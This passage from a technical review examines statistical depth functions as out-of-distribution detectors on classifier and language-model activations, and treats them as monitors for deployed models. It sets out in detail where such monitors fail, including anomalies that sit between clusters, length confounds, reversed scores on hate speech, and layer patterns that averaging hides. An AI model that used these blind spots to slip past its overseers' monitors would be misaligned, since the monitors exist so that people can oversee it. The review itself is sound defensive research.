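Two of the detectors compared with depth used only the classifier's output. One took the highest class probability, and the other, the energy score, combined the logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. Both had an AUROC of about 90% and a false-alarm rate of about 45%. Output-based scores are weak baselines on text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that several of them missed a large majority of OOD texts when applied to BART, another pretrained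 model, after it was trained on MNLI. Mahalanobis distance, which uses a reference set as depth does, was a stronger baseline.

### What averaging the layers does

TRUSTED can average a transformer's layers, of which standard BERT has 12, because they all produce vectors of the same length. Whether averaging helps depends on how an anomaly appears across the layers. Suppose ordinary texts vary independently from layer to layer, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The average over 12 layers then has a standard deviation of 0.29. An anomaly that shifts every layer by the same amount also shifts the average by that amount, so it stands out 3.5 times as clearly as in a single layer. An anomaly that shifts only one layer shifts the average by a twelfth as much, so it stands out only 29% as clearly as in that layer alone. In a real transformer, each layer builds on the previous layer's output,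 so variation is correlated across layers. This makes the gain smaller and the loss larger, although a shift in an early layer also tends to carry over into later ones.

Colombo and colleagues compared averaging with other choices of activations, for both IRW depth and Mahalanobis distance:

| Activations | IRW depth: AUROC | IRW depth: false alarms | Mahalanobis: AUROC | Mahalanobis: false alarms |
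|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 92.6% | 37.8% | 93.8% | 19.8% |
| Logits | 82.4% | 68.5% | 71.7% | 62.6% |
| Last layer combined with logits | 95.9% | 15.5% | 83.6% | 81.5% |
| All layers, concatenated | 96.1% | 19.1% | 90.4% | 28.9% |
| All layers, averaged | 97.0% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 40.2% |

On the last layer alone, Mahalanobis distance had a slightly higher AUROC than IRW depth, which produced nearly twice as many false alarms. Averaging the layers increased the AUROC of IRW depth by 4.4 points and reduced that of Mahalanobis distance by 12.6. The headline result therefore compares detectors that differ in both the score and the activations they use.

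Colombo and colleagues see the result as evidence that OOD detection needs information from the entire network. The table only partly supports this, because IRW depth on the last layer and the logits, without any earlier layers, had practically the same false-alarm rate as TRUSTED.

It is also unclear why averaging hurts Mahalanobis distance. Colombo and colleagues suggest that this score assumes normally distributed activations, and that averaged activations may violate the assumption. But averaging usually makes data more normal. Poor covariance estimates are another possible cause. An average class in 20 Newsgroups has about 750 training texts, too few to give an invertible covariance matrix for BERT's activations. Yet last-layer Mahalanobis distance did well on 20 Newsgroups and best of all on TREC, the smallest dataset. Concatenation also hurt performance less than averaging did, even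 though it makes the vectors up to 12 times as long and the covariance much harder to estimate.

Comparing IRW depth with plain distance from the class mean and with the affine-invariant version of IRW depth would help explain the gain, but the published comparison includes neither. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, IRW depth uses ranks instead of distances and leaves the activations unwhitened. As the previous section showed, unwhitened IRW depth in high dimensions orders points roughly by their ordinary distance from the centre, unless a few directions dominate the variance. Plain distance from the class mean might therefore work just as well on averaged layers.

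### Where depth wins and loses

TRUSTED's advantage over last-layer Mahalanobis distance varied greatly with the dataset on which the classifier was trained:

| Training dataset | TRUSTED: AUROC | Mahalanobis: AUROC | TRUSTED: false alarms | Mahalanobis: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 98.4% | 97.6% | 8.0% | 10.1% |
| IMDB | 98.6% | 93.3% | 8.0% | 19.3% |
| SST-2 | 93.8% | 86.3% | 30.7% | 43.0% |
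| TREC | 97.6% | 99.0% | 12.2% | 4.4% |

Nearly all of TRUSTED's average gain comes from the two film-review datasets. On TREC, Mahalanobis distance did better with all three encoders, and TRUSTED raised almost three times as many false alarms.

SST-2 was the hardest dataset for every method. TRUSTED flagged nearly one in three normal sentences, and the two output-based scores flagged about three in four. SST-2's resemblance to IMDB can explain only part of this. IMDB was one of seven OOD datasets for the SST-2 classifiers, so even a 100% false-alarm rate on that pair would add only 14 points to the average.

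The choice of encoder mattered less. TRUSTED had an AUROC of 97.4% with BERT, 97.3% with DistilBERT and 96.3% with RoBERTa, while Mahalanobis distance had 95.9%, 94.1% and 91.7%. RoBERTa gave the most accurate classifiers overall, but TRUSTED's false alarm rate was also highest with RoBERTa, at 19.1% compared with 12.6% for BERT. Colombo and colleagues therefore recommend BERT or DistilBERT where OOD detection is important, even if the classifier is somewhat less accurate. TRUSTED was best for 22 of the 24 combinations of encoder and OOD dataset. Mahalanobis distance was slightly better for the other two, BERT with MNLI and BERT with WMT16.

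The results also vary widely around these averages. Across combinations, the standard deviation of the AUROC was 4.0 points for TRUSTED and 9.8 for Mahalanobis distance. The standard deviation of the false-alarm rate was 19.2 points for TRUSTED and 23.7 for Mahalanobis distance, larger than the average rates, so an average of 15.4% is a poor guide to any particular classifier. With BERT, for example, TRUSTED's false-alarm rate was 0.4% on 20 Newsgroups and 32.0% on SST-2.

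The difference between the detectors could still be consistent despite these large spreads, because both were tested on the same classifiers and texts. But the average isn't very certain, even with 1,440 combinations, because they all come from the same four training datasets. TRUSTED did better on three of the four and Mahalanobis distance on one, which is weak evidence of which would do better on a fifth.

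### Longer training makes detection harder

Colombo and colleagues also measured detection during fine-tuning. Accuracy levelled off after about 2,000 steps on three of the datasets and 6,000 on 20 Newsgroups, but detection got worse with further training. The false-alarm rate worsened more than the AUROC. The one exception was Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa, which began to outperform TRUSTED after 10,000 steps.

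They advise stopping training early, which doesn't help an operator who has to monitor a model that someone else has already trained. The published averages may also overstate how well depth detects out-of-distribution text in such a model, because they include checkpoints from as early as 1,000 steps.

### A wider benchmark reverses the result

Later tests of depth on OOD text appear to be rare. The most extensive is in *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023), by researchers at some of the same institutions, so it is not a fully independent replication. They assembled a benchmark called MILTOOD-C, with more than 180 pairs of normal and OOD datasets in English, French, German and Spanish. Its classifiers distinguish between 2 and 150 classes, whereas the 2022 experiment stopped at 20. The average results were as follows:

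| Score | Last layer: AUROC | Last layer: false alarms | Averaged layers: AUROC | Averaged layers: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRW depth | 66% | 79% | 74% | 64% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 92% | 25% | 80% | 61% |
| Cosine similarity | 92% | 22% | 93% | 19% |

Cosine similarity here measures the angle between a text's activation and that of the most similar training text. IRW depth on averaged layers, the TRUSTED method, did worse than cosine similarity, last-layer Mahalanobis distance, and even the classifier's highest class probability, which had an AUROC of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 39%. The additional languages don't explain this result, because IRW depth had an AUROC of 75% on the English datasets alone.

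The 2022 finding that averaging the layers helps IRW depth and hurts Mahalanobis distance did hold up. Averaging was still a crude way to combine layers. With the best single layer for each pair of datasets, IRW depth would have reached 90%, but the best layer changes with the kind of OOD text, and finding it requires examples of that text. The problem seems particular to language. In a smaller experiment with a vision transformer, an image classifier built on the same architecture, the last layer was always a good choice.

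How far depth fell behind is uncertain, because the paper's figures for Mahalanobis distance disagree. Its average for English is 92%, but a breakdown by training dataset gives values that average only about 80%, compared with 76% for IRW depth. For the four datasets of the 2022 experiment, the breakdown looks like this:

| Training dataset | TRUSTED, 2022 | Mahalanobis, 2022 | IRW depth on averaged layers, MILTOOD-C | Last-layer Mahalanobis, MILTOOD-C |
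|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 98.4% | 97.6% | 87% | 93% |
| IMDB | 98.6% | 93.3% | 91% | 77% |
| SST-2 | 93.8% | 86.3% | 77% | 72% |
| TREC | 97.6% | 99.0% | 72% | 83% |

On these figures, depth again does better than the other method on film reviews and worse on TREC, but the ranking on 20 Newsgroups reverses. Both methods score far lower than in 2022, and the different OOD datasets may not explain the whole drop.

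The treatment of classes may be part of the reason. TRUSTED compares a text with its predicted class. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* describes scoring the text against every class and keeping the lowest score. This makes sense for a distance, where a low score means that the text fits the class. A low depth means a poor fit, so the lowest depth belongs to the class that the text fits worst, and the printed formulas do not reverse the sign. If the code followed these formulas, the benchmark understated what depth can do. On a 50-class version of TREC, IRW depth on averaged layers had an AUROC of 50%, the value that results when every text gets the same score. Keeping the lowest depth could produce such ties. If a class has only one reference text, for example, every other text has a depth of 0 in that class, because the reference text always lies on one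 side of the text being scored.

The best detector in the paper also used IRW depth, but applied it to the sequence of cosine scores from all layers instead of to the activations. It had an AUROC of 99%, so not every use of depth performs as poorly as TRUSTED's method.

*Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings* (2023) ranks and describes collections of texts using depth functions for directional data, which compare the angles of vectors and ignore their lengths. The success of cosine similarity suggests that these functions are also good candidates for OOD detection.

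### From small classifiers to current language models

The encoders in the 2022 experiment have around 100 million parameters in their standard sizes, far fewer than a current large language model. The results show that their activations contain information about OOD text that the final class probabilities lack. The method of averaging and projecting doesn't depend on the size of the network, but other parts of the design don't apply to a model that writes text.

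TRUSTED needs a predicted class to select its reference set. A chatbot that answers questions, writes code and translates does not predict a class, and a single reference set for all these activities would probably contain many separate groups. TRUSTED's average over layers may also behave differently in another model. For example, if activations grow from layer to layer, the average mostly reflects the last few layers.

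A generative model produces an activation for every token (a word or part of a word) in both the prompt and its own answer, so a monitor needs a way to combine them. The method used can greatly affect the error rate. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual average over tokens with a learned weighting. This reduced the false positive rate at 95% true positives from 27.84% to 4.67% on a summarisation task, but only from 77.08% to 70.37% on English-to-French translation.

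It is also unclear what counts as OOD for a model trained on much of the internet. An operator could define normal inputs as one application's usual traffic, but the inputs most important to detect, such as abusive messages, may resemble that traffic much more closely than a film review resembles a question.

In experiments closer to this situation, Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, computed anomaly scores from the activations of language models as texts passed through their layers. On a spam dataset, one score had an AUROC of 91.9%, but this fell to 53.0% when the normal and anomalous texts had matching lengths, so the score had mostly been detecting length. Length could also explain part of TRUSTED's success, since IMDB contains whole reviews while TREC contains single questions, and Colombo and colleagues do not report results for texts of matched length.

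With length controlled, a distance score fitted to normal texts had an AUROC of 44.4% on hate speech, worse than guessing. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 64.4% with the same features, so the features carried some information about which texts were hate speech, but the distance score ranked the texts the wrong way round. Saghir found similar reversals on other datasets, including one for irony. In these cases, the centre of the anomalous texts was further from the centre of the normal texts, but the anomalous texts were more tightly bunched.

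IRW depth would have the same problem. In the standard normal cloud with 768 dimensions from the previous section, a normal activation lies about 27.7 from the mean. Suppose the anomalous activations are centred ten standard deviations from that mean, but have a standard deviation of only 0.9 in each coordinate. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples would separate the two groups almost perfectly. But a typical anomaly lies √(10² + 0.81 × 768) ≈ 26.9 from the mean of the normal activations, so by IRW depth it is slightly more central than a normal input. Even with unlimited random directions, the AUROC would be about 20%, and Mahalanobis distance would do no better.

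## What if normal activations form several clusters or curved shapes?

Most depth functions, including halfspace and IRW depth, treat a distribution as having one centre. If normal activations form several clusters or a curved band, an anomaly in the empty space between them can score as more typical than any normal input. Scoring each class separately solves part of the problem. The best-tested remedy for the rest is a version of lens depth that measures distance along the data. It beat Mahalanobis distance by two to three AUROC points on image classifiers with only 25-dimensional final activations, but results on standard networks were mixed.

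### Why the gap looks central

*A local depth measure for general data* (2018) traces the problem to decrease along rays, one of the four standard properties of a depth function. Under this property, depth can't rise as a point moves away from the centre in a straight line, so it can't be low in a gap and high again in the cluster beyond it. *Local Half-Region Depth for Functional Data* (2015) notes that a single centre was "almost a postulate" in early work on depth.

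A small example shows the effect. Take two copies of the five-point data set used earlier, a square with its centre, and move one to (−5, 0) and the other to (5, 0). The origin now lies in the gap, more than four units from the nearest data point. Yet any line through the origin that misses the data points has five of them on each side, so the origin has a halfspace depth of 0.5. At the centre of a cluster, a vertical cut leaves only three of the ten points on the outer side. Two other depths also rank the gap higher:

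| Depth function | Gap, (0, 0) | Cluster centre, (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspace | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| IRW | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Mahalanobis | 1.00 | 0.53 |

With any of these scores, a threshold that caught the point in the gap would also flag all ten data points.

The same thing happens in high dimensions. Suppose normal activations form two standard normal clouds in 768 dimensions, centred ten units either side of the origin, and anomalies form a third such cloud centred on the origin. A normal activation then lies about 29.5 units from the overall mean and an anomaly about 27.7. The approximation for IRW depth in the section on high dimensions gives an AUROC of about 4%, so the detector rates the normal activation as more unusual than the anomaly in about 96% of pairs.

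### One depth per class

The obvious fix is to compute depth separately for each class. TRUSTED uses the depth in the predicted class, while *Combining Statistical Depth and Fermat Distance for Uncertainty Quantification* (Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues, 2024) computes the depth in every class and keeps the highest. If the two squares are two classes, both methods give the gap a score of 0 and each cluster centre a score of 0.6. In the 768-dimensional example, comparing each activation only with the nearer cloud raises the AUROC from about 4% to about 93%.

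This requires class labels for the reference set. For a model that writes text, an operator would first have to choose the number of groups and divide the activations into them.

A single class can also have an irregular shape. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. They then fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class in the network's final activations, which is the assumption behind Mahalanobis distance. The Gaussians fitted the data badly, and even plain distance to the nearest class centre followed the data better, so training had not turned each crescent into a rounded cloud.

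### Lens depth and Fermat distance

Lens depth is the chance that a point lies in the overlap of two balls centred on two random reference points, each with radius equal to the distance between them. In symbols,

LD(x, P) = P( max{D(x, X₁), D(x, X₂)} ≤ D(X₁, X₂) ),

where X₁ and X₂ are independent random points from the distribution P and D is a distance. For a finite reference set, we count the share of pairs that are at least as far from each other as the new point is from either of them.

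The definition works with any distance, and this flexibility is why Nguyen and colleagues chose it. With ordinary straight-line distance, lens depth handled a Gaussian cloud well but failed on a crescent. They replaced it with the sample Fermat distance, which measures the cheapest chain of hops from one reference point to another:

D(x, y) = the minimum, over all chains q₁, …, qₖ of reference points from x to y, of |q₂ − q₁|^α + … + |qₖ − qₖ₋₁|^α.

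With α = 1, the direct route has the smallest total. A larger α penalizes long hops disproportionately. At α = 3, one hop of length 2 adds 8 to the total, while ten hops of length 0.2 add only 0.08 together. Short hops are available only where reference points lie close together, so the route with the smallest total stays inside dense regions and follows their curves.

To see the effect on depth, place seven reference points at equal intervals along a semicircle of radius 1, from (1, 0) over (0, 1) to (−1, 0). They form 21 pairs. Counting lenses gives these depths:

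| α | Middle of the band, (0, 1) | End of the band, (1, 0) | Empty centre, (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 |

With straight-line distance, the empty centre is as deep as the middle of the band. At α = 3, hop lengths are cubed, so the distance along the whole band, in six hops of length 0.52, is only 0.83, while the distance from the centre to any reference point is 1. Any two reference points are therefore closer to each other than to the centre, so the centre lies in no lens. Halfspace depth can't distinguish the centre from the reference points, because it gives the centre and all seven points the same value, 1/7.

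The table already includes a correction. The original sample Fermat distance starts from the reference point nearest to x and ignores the distance to it. Nguyen and colleagues prove that every point then has the same depth as its nearest reference point, however far away that is. In the example, (0, 100) would score 0.71. Their modified distance adds the cost of the hop from x to the data:

D′(x, y) = the minimum, over all reference points q, of |x − q|^α + D(q, y).

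This changes nothing for a reference point, but if a point is far from the data, the added distance exceeds every distance within the reference set, and the point's depth falls to 0.

The method needs enough reference points to make short hops possible. On a two-dimensional spiral of 1,000 points, it still gave the right shape with 200 randomly chosen reference points but failed with 50 or 60.

### Results on image classifiers

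In the first experiment, the normal inputs came from FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, and the OOD inputs were handwritten digits from MNIST. Lens depth had an AUROC of 97.1%, compared with 94.2% for Mahalanobis distance and 94.3% for plain distance to the nearest class centre. Nguyen and colleagues took the Mahalanobis figure from a 2019 paper by Ren and colleagues, so it wasn't measured on the same networks. In a separate test of ways to choose reference points, lens depth reached at most 95.5% on the same pair of datasets. The difference may be due to scaling. For the 97.1% result, Nguyen and colleagues scaled each activation to length 1, which they say helped slightly.

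A second experiment used CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles) as normal data and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) as OOD data. Lens depth had an AUROC of 93.6%. A nearest-neighbour detector, which uses the distance to a nearby reference point, had 92.6% on the same networks. Sun and colleagues, who introduced that detector in 2022, had reported 95.9% with their own networks, so changing the network made a larger difference than changing the score. This comparison appears in the first version of the paper but not in the final one.

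The final version compares lens depth with Gaussian fitting more widely. Each cell below gives the AUROC of lens depth, then that of the Gaussian fit, with CIFAR-10 as normal data:

| Network | OOD: Tiny-ImageNet | OOD: CIFAR-100 | OOD: SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with a 25-number final layer | 96.5% / 94.5% | 89.2% / 86.4% | 93.6% / 91.4% |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 92.7% / 93.7% | 90.0% / 87.2% | 95.0% / 94.7% |
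| Wide-ResNet-28-10 with spectral normalisation | 92.6% / 91.1% | 90.6% / 91.3% | 93.9% / 97.9% |

Spectral normalisation constrains the network during training so that its output changes more smoothly with its input. The Gaussian figures in the last row come from another paper. Lens depth won all three comparisons on the first network but only three of the six on the others.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that these tests understate the value of following the data's shape. If OOD inputs are far from the normal ones, an ellipsoid around each class separates the two even when the class isn't ellipsoidal. They therefore trained networks on nine of a dataset's ten classes and used the tenth as OOD. On MNIST, lens depth had an AUROC of 96.9%, compared with 89.8% for Gaussian fitting. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 80.6% and 75.9%. The gains are larger than those in the table, which supports the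 argument, though again only for networks with 25-number activations.

Nguyen and colleagues reduced the final layer from 256 numbers to 25 to save computation, and report no loss of classification accuracy. The reduction may also have helped detection. In a standard normal cloud with 768 dimensions, almost any two points are about 39 apart, give or take 1. At α = 7, the value used in the experiments, a detour through a third point counts as shorter than the direct hop only if both of its hops are under roughly 35.5. Such hops are very rare, so the method nearly always uses the direct hop and reduces to lens depth with straight-line distance. In 25 dimensions, points are about 7 apart, also give or take 1, and the hops need to be under 6.4, which is common. Real activations may vary mainly in a few directions, so the method could still work on a wide layer, but the mixed results on the standard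 networks are a reason for doubt.

The main drawback is the number of pairs to check, which grows with the square of the number of reference points per class. With all 6,000 training images in each of FashionMNIST's ten classes, scoring one input means checking 180 million pairs. With 1,500 per class, it means checking 11 million. Using fewer points doesn't necessarily make detection worse. When Nguyen and colleagues grouped each class into 500 small clusters and used the cluster centres as reference points, the AUROC was 95.4%, compared with 94.4% for 1,500 randomly chosen images.

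Fermat distance does not solve the problem of separate clusters. When Nguyen and colleagues treated three Gaussian clusters as one distribution, the space between them had a high depth. To see why, suppose there are two equal clusters. Two random reference points fall in different clusters half the time, and the path between them crosses the gap in one long hop. The hop from the middle of the gap to either cluster is half as long, so at α = 7 it adds only 1/128 as much to the Fermat distance. The midpoint therefore lies in the lens of almost every such pair and has a depth of about 0.5.

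A class that forms two separate clusters would produce this error even if the monitor computed depth separately for each class. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the limitation but expect it to be rare, because a well-trained classifier should bring similar inputs together. That is plausible for ten kinds of photographs, but less so for a broad class such as "harmless request", whose members may have little in common.

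### Replacing the flat cut

Several researchers have changed the shape of the cut in halfspace depth but kept the search for the worst cut. In 2011, Agostinelli and Romanazzi proposed local halfspace depth, which replaces each halfspace with a slab of fixed width. In the two-square example, a slab of width 3 gives the gap a depth of 0 and the cluster centres a depth of 0.3. A slab of width 7 reaches the next cluster, and the gap's depth returns to 0.5.

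*Fast kernel half-space depth for data with non-convex supports* (Castellanos, Mozharovskyi and colleagues, 2023) uses balls instead. Sphere depth is the smallest share of the data in any ball of radius r whose surface passes through the new point. A point in a gap wider than the ball scores 0. But every such ball fits inside a halfspace that also has the point on its boundary, so sphere depth is never higher than halfspace depth, and the same is true of slab depth. In hundreds of dimensions, halfspace depth is 0 for nearly every activation, so sphere depth and slab depth are too. Castellanos and colleagues reduce this problem by replacing the ball's sharp edge with a gradual one.

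Castellanos and Mozharovskyi (2025), in *Data Depth as a Risk*, generalise the cut to any classifier. To score a new point, their method does the following:

1. Label all reference points positive and the new point negative, and give the new point as much weight as the whole reference set.
2. Choose a family of classifiers and find the one that separates the two labels with the smallest loss (a measure of its errors).
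3. Use this loss as the depth.

If the classifiers are flat cuts and the loss is the weighted share of errors, the result is half the halfspace depth. The new point carries half the total weight, so the best cut classifies it correctly, and the only errors are the reference points on the same side.

More flexible classifiers can handle several clusters. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel can draw a closed boundary around a point in a gap between clusters without enclosing any reference points, so the loss is small. A boundary around a point inside a cluster would also enclose its neighbours, so the loss is larger. On 400 points in two well-separated Gaussian clusters, the resulting depth was high in the middle of each cluster and decreased outwards. But a classifier that is too flexible can isolate any point, which makes every depth 0. A penalty on complexity prevents this, but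 the user has to choose its strength.

On nine standard anomaly-detection datasets, the support vector machine depth had an average AUROC of 87%. The local outlier factor, a method based on the density around each point, averaged 78%, and a one-class support vector machine averaged 72%. The choice of classifier for the depth mattered, because a version based on a small neural network averaged 73% and fell to 33% on one dataset, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

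In tests on images, the normal data were one class of MNIST or FashionMNIST and the anomalies came from the other nine. The average results were as follows:

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression depth | 97% | 92% |
| Support vector machine depth | 92% | 87% |
| Deep SVDD, a neural network detector | 95% | 93% |

Logistic regression uses a flat boundary. Castellanos and Mozharovskyi prove that without a penalty its depth regions are convex, so it can't give a gap between clusters a lower depth than the clusters on both sides. It still did better than the flexible version on both datasets. These tests used raw pixels, not activations, but they suggest that being able to represent several clusters doesn't always help.

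They also tested the methods on contaminated data, replacing 10% of a Gaussian cluster with points from a second cluster some distance away. The one-class support vector machine gave these points high scores, while the new depth left most of them outside its deepest region. An operator wants them left out if they are bad data. If they are legitimate but uncommon requests, leaving them out produces false alarms, and the operator can't tell which case applies from the positions of the points.

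### Eikonal depth: the easiest way out

The eikonal depth of Molina-Fructuoso and Murray measures how much data a point has to pass through to escape from the distribution. For a distribution with density ρ,

D(x) = the minimum, over all paths from x to infinity, of ∫ φ(ρ) ds,

where the integral adds up φ(ρ) along the path, and φ is an increasing function with φ(0) = 0, such as φ(ρ) = ρ. A path through dense regions is expensive and one through empty space is free.

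On a line with φ(ρ) = ρ, eikonal depth equals halfspace depth, so it also gives points in the gap between two clusters too high a depth, because every path out of the gap passes through a cluster. In the plane, a path can go around the clusters, so if the density is zero outside two separate clusters, every point between them has an eikonal depth of 0. For two equal Gaussian clusters, Molina-Fructuoso and Murray estimate that each has its own deepest point once their centres are more than about four standard deviations apart.

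Curved shapes work too, provided they are open. A path from the hollow of a crescent can leave through the opening. A closed ring, like the one in the first section, still causes an error if paths must run to infinity. Every path out of the hole has to cross the band, so the hole is at least as deep as the band.

Eikonal depth has little experimental support as an anomaly detector. Molina-Fructuoso and Murray applied it to the handwritten fours in MNIST by linking each image to its ten nearest neighbours and finding the paths with the lowest total weight through the resulting network. The deepest fours looked neat and the shallow ones untidy, but Molina-Fructuoso and Murray reported no detection rates. They also had to specify where the distribution ends, and used the images of all other digits as the boundary, but a monitor for unforeseen anomalies has no such examples.

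The score is also fragile at individual points. Molina-Fructuoso and Murray show that removing a tiny amount of density along a thin path can make the depth of a chosen point as low as desired. They think such small changes are unlikely to alter the depth over a large region.

### How much simplicity is left?

Depth is attractive as a monitor because it needs no model of the data and, apart from the number of random directions, almost no settings. But every method that follows the data's geometry adds at least one setting, such as the width of a slab, the radius of a ball, the exponent α or the penalty on a classifier. *β-integrated local depth and corresponding partitioned local depth representation* (2025) describes the same kind of setting in kernelised spatial depth, a bandwidth that determines how local the score is. These settings influence how large an empty region must be before it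 counts as a gap. An operator without examples of anomalies has little basis for choosing the settings, which is why Castellanos and colleagues describe tuning kernel methods as cumbersome.

Nguyen and colleagues consider their method to have almost no settings to tune because α hardly matters once it is large enough. Their evidence is a set of plots for two-dimensional spirals and crescents with α from 3 to 15. They used α = 7 in all detection experiments and did not report how AUROC changes with α.

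Lens depth with Fermat distance still gives a score between 0 and 1 that can be read as a share of pairs, and it doesn't require retraining the monitored network. But it loses affine invariance, because stretching one coordinate changes which hops are short. It also takes far more computation than a nearest-neighbour detector. With 500 reference points in each of ten classes, lens depth checks about 1.2 million pairs for every input, while a nearest-neighbour search needs 5,000 distances. In the one comparison on the same networks, lens depth's AUROC was only one point higher.

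## Can depth flag an unusual path through the layers?

In principle, depth can flag an unusual path, because some depth functions for curves detect inputs that score normally at every layer but combine those scores in a way that normal inputs almost never do. In experiments, combining scores from several layers often improved OOD detection, and in one case reached an AUROC of 99% with IRW depth. But most of the gain seems to come from pooling evidence across layers, not from recognising odd paths. Recent monitors for language models also follow trajectories, but they don't appear to use depth.

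### Normal at every layer, unusual as a whole

TRUSTED averages a text's activations over the layers before scoring them, so it loses the path through them. An alternative is to reduce each layer's activation to one number, such as its similarity to the training data, and keep these numbers in layer order as a layer trajectory.

Suppose the scores of ordinary inputs at two layers each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.95. An input that scores high at one layer then nearly always scores high at the other. A new input scores 1.5 at the first layer and −1.5 at the second. Neither score is unusual alone, since about 13% of ordinary inputs lie at least that far from the mean at each layer. But the two scores differ by 3, which is more than nine times the standard deviation of that difference among ordinary inputs (0.32).

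Whether a depth function notices depends on how it treats the pair:

| Score | Usual pattern, (1.5, 1.5) | Broken pattern, (1.5, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two layers' depths | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Halfspace depth of the pair | 0.06 | 10⁻²¹ |
| IRW depth of the pair | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Affine-invariant IRW depth of the pair | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Averaging the layers' separate depths misses the anomaly completely. Unwhitened IRW depth does worse. It ranks the broken pattern as more central than the usual one because the mismatch lies in a low-variance direction, where this depth is weak, as shown earlier. Whitening the scores first corrects this.

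### Depth functions for curves

A trajectory through many layers is a curve, and statisticians have been developing depth functions for curves since the early 2000s. *Curve Band Depth* (2026) divides them into integral depths, which average a depth along the curve, and infimal depths, which impose a condition on the whole curve. Four common versions work as follows:

- Integrated depth finds the depth of the curve's value at each layer, relative to the reference values at that layer, and averages the results.
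- Infimal halfspace depth takes the lowest of these values instead of the average.
- Band depth draws two random reference curves and fills in the region between them. The depth is the chance that the entire new curve lies inside this band.
- Modified band depth is the average share of layers at which the new curve lies inside the band.

Bands can also use more than two curves. With two, the new value at a given layer lies inside the band with probability 2F(1 − F), where F is the share of reference values below it. Modified band depth is therefore a form of integrated depth, as Chakraborty and Chaudhuri (2014) point out in *On data depth in infinite dimensional spaces*.

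We can compare the four using ten flat reference curves at heights 1 to 10 over ten layers. This is an extreme case of correlated layers, because each normal input has the same score at every layer.

| New curve | Integrated | Infimal | Band | Modified band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Flat at 3.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Flat at 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
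| At 5.5, but 100 at one layer | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Alternating between 3.5 and 7.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

A brief spike, however high, hardly changes the two averages, because it affects only one layer in ten. Infimal depth and band depth both drop to 0. The zigzag is harder to detect. *Shape Outlier Detection and Visualization for Functional Data* (2013) calls such a curve a shape outlier and notes that these outliers are hidden in the middle of the sample. Three of the depths give the zigzag the same score as a flat curve at 3.5. Band depth gives it a lower score, but only as low as that of a normal curve near the edge.

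None of the four scores depends on the order of the layers, so they all stay the same if one shuffles the layers of every curve in the same way. *Band depths based on multiple time instances* (Cascos and Molchanov, 2017) proves this for band depth. It also shows that for a finite number of layers, the band is a box with one side per layer, so a curve can follow any path inside it.

They address this by examining several layers at once. For every pair of layers, the new curve's two values must lie in the convex hull of the corresponding values of the reference curves that form the band. In the example, only flat curves pass this test, so the zigzag's depth falls to 0. For realistic data, each band needs at least three reference curves, because two points in a plane span only a line segment, and a new point will almost never fall on it. *Functional Outlier Detection and Taxonomy by Sequential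 Transformations* (2018) uses a similar idea for integrated depth, averaging the joint depth over pairs of points on the curve. With 12 layers, there are 66 pairs to score.

Bočinec, Nagy and Yeon (2025), in *Projection depth for functional data*, tested a case much like the two-layer example. They built 500 normal curves from six polynomials whose coefficients had correlations of 0.95, then added 50 outliers. The outliers' coefficients mostly stayed within the normal ranges but broke the correlations. They report that their version of projection depth detects shape outliers effectively. It measures the whole curve in many directions but skips those in which normal curves hardly vary. They recommend skipping only a few directions, which matters for layer trajectories because a broken correlation shows up in a direction of low variance, such as the difference between two layers.

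### Why some curve depths collapse to zero

Band depth counts a band only if the curve stays inside it at every layer, which becomes less likely as layers are added. If the layers were independent, a normal new curve would lie between two random reference curves at a given layer with probability 1/3, since each of the three is equally likely to be in the middle. Over 12 layers, the probability is (1/3)¹², or about two in a million. A reference set of 1,000 curves forms about 500,000 pairs, so on average only about one band would contain the new curve. Over 100 points, the probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The probability falls more slowly when layers are correlated, and it doesn't fall for the flat curves above because they never cross.

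For continuous curves, Chakraborty and Chaudhuri prove that band depth is exactly 0 for almost every curve from a class of random processes that includes Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. When they simulated 50 such curves, all had a band depth of 0. Among 32 much smoother curves, recorded from a person's lower lip during the word "bob", the highest band depth was 0.006. The values of integrated and modified band depth were well spread out on the same data, but these depths overlook brief spikes.

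Treating the curve as one long vector does not avoid the problem. Bočinec and colleagues prove that ordinary projection depth is 0 for almost every curve from a Gaussian distribution with infinitely many dimensions. Such a distribution always has directions with almost no variation, and a new curve looks extreme in some of them. Even for a trajectory of 12 scores, if the scores are jointly normal, the halfspace depth is typically only about 0.0003. Estimating such small values takes many thousands of reference trajectories.

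### A trajectory detector for images

Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a detector on the idea that OOD images follow unusual paths through a classifier. It works in five steps:

1. For every layer and class, average the activations of the training images.
2. For a new image, project each layer's activation onto each class mean. This gives the length of the activation multiplied by the cosine of its angle to the mean.
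3. Average these projections over the classes, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. Each layer now has one score, and so do the logits.
4. Divide each score by the largest training score at that layer.
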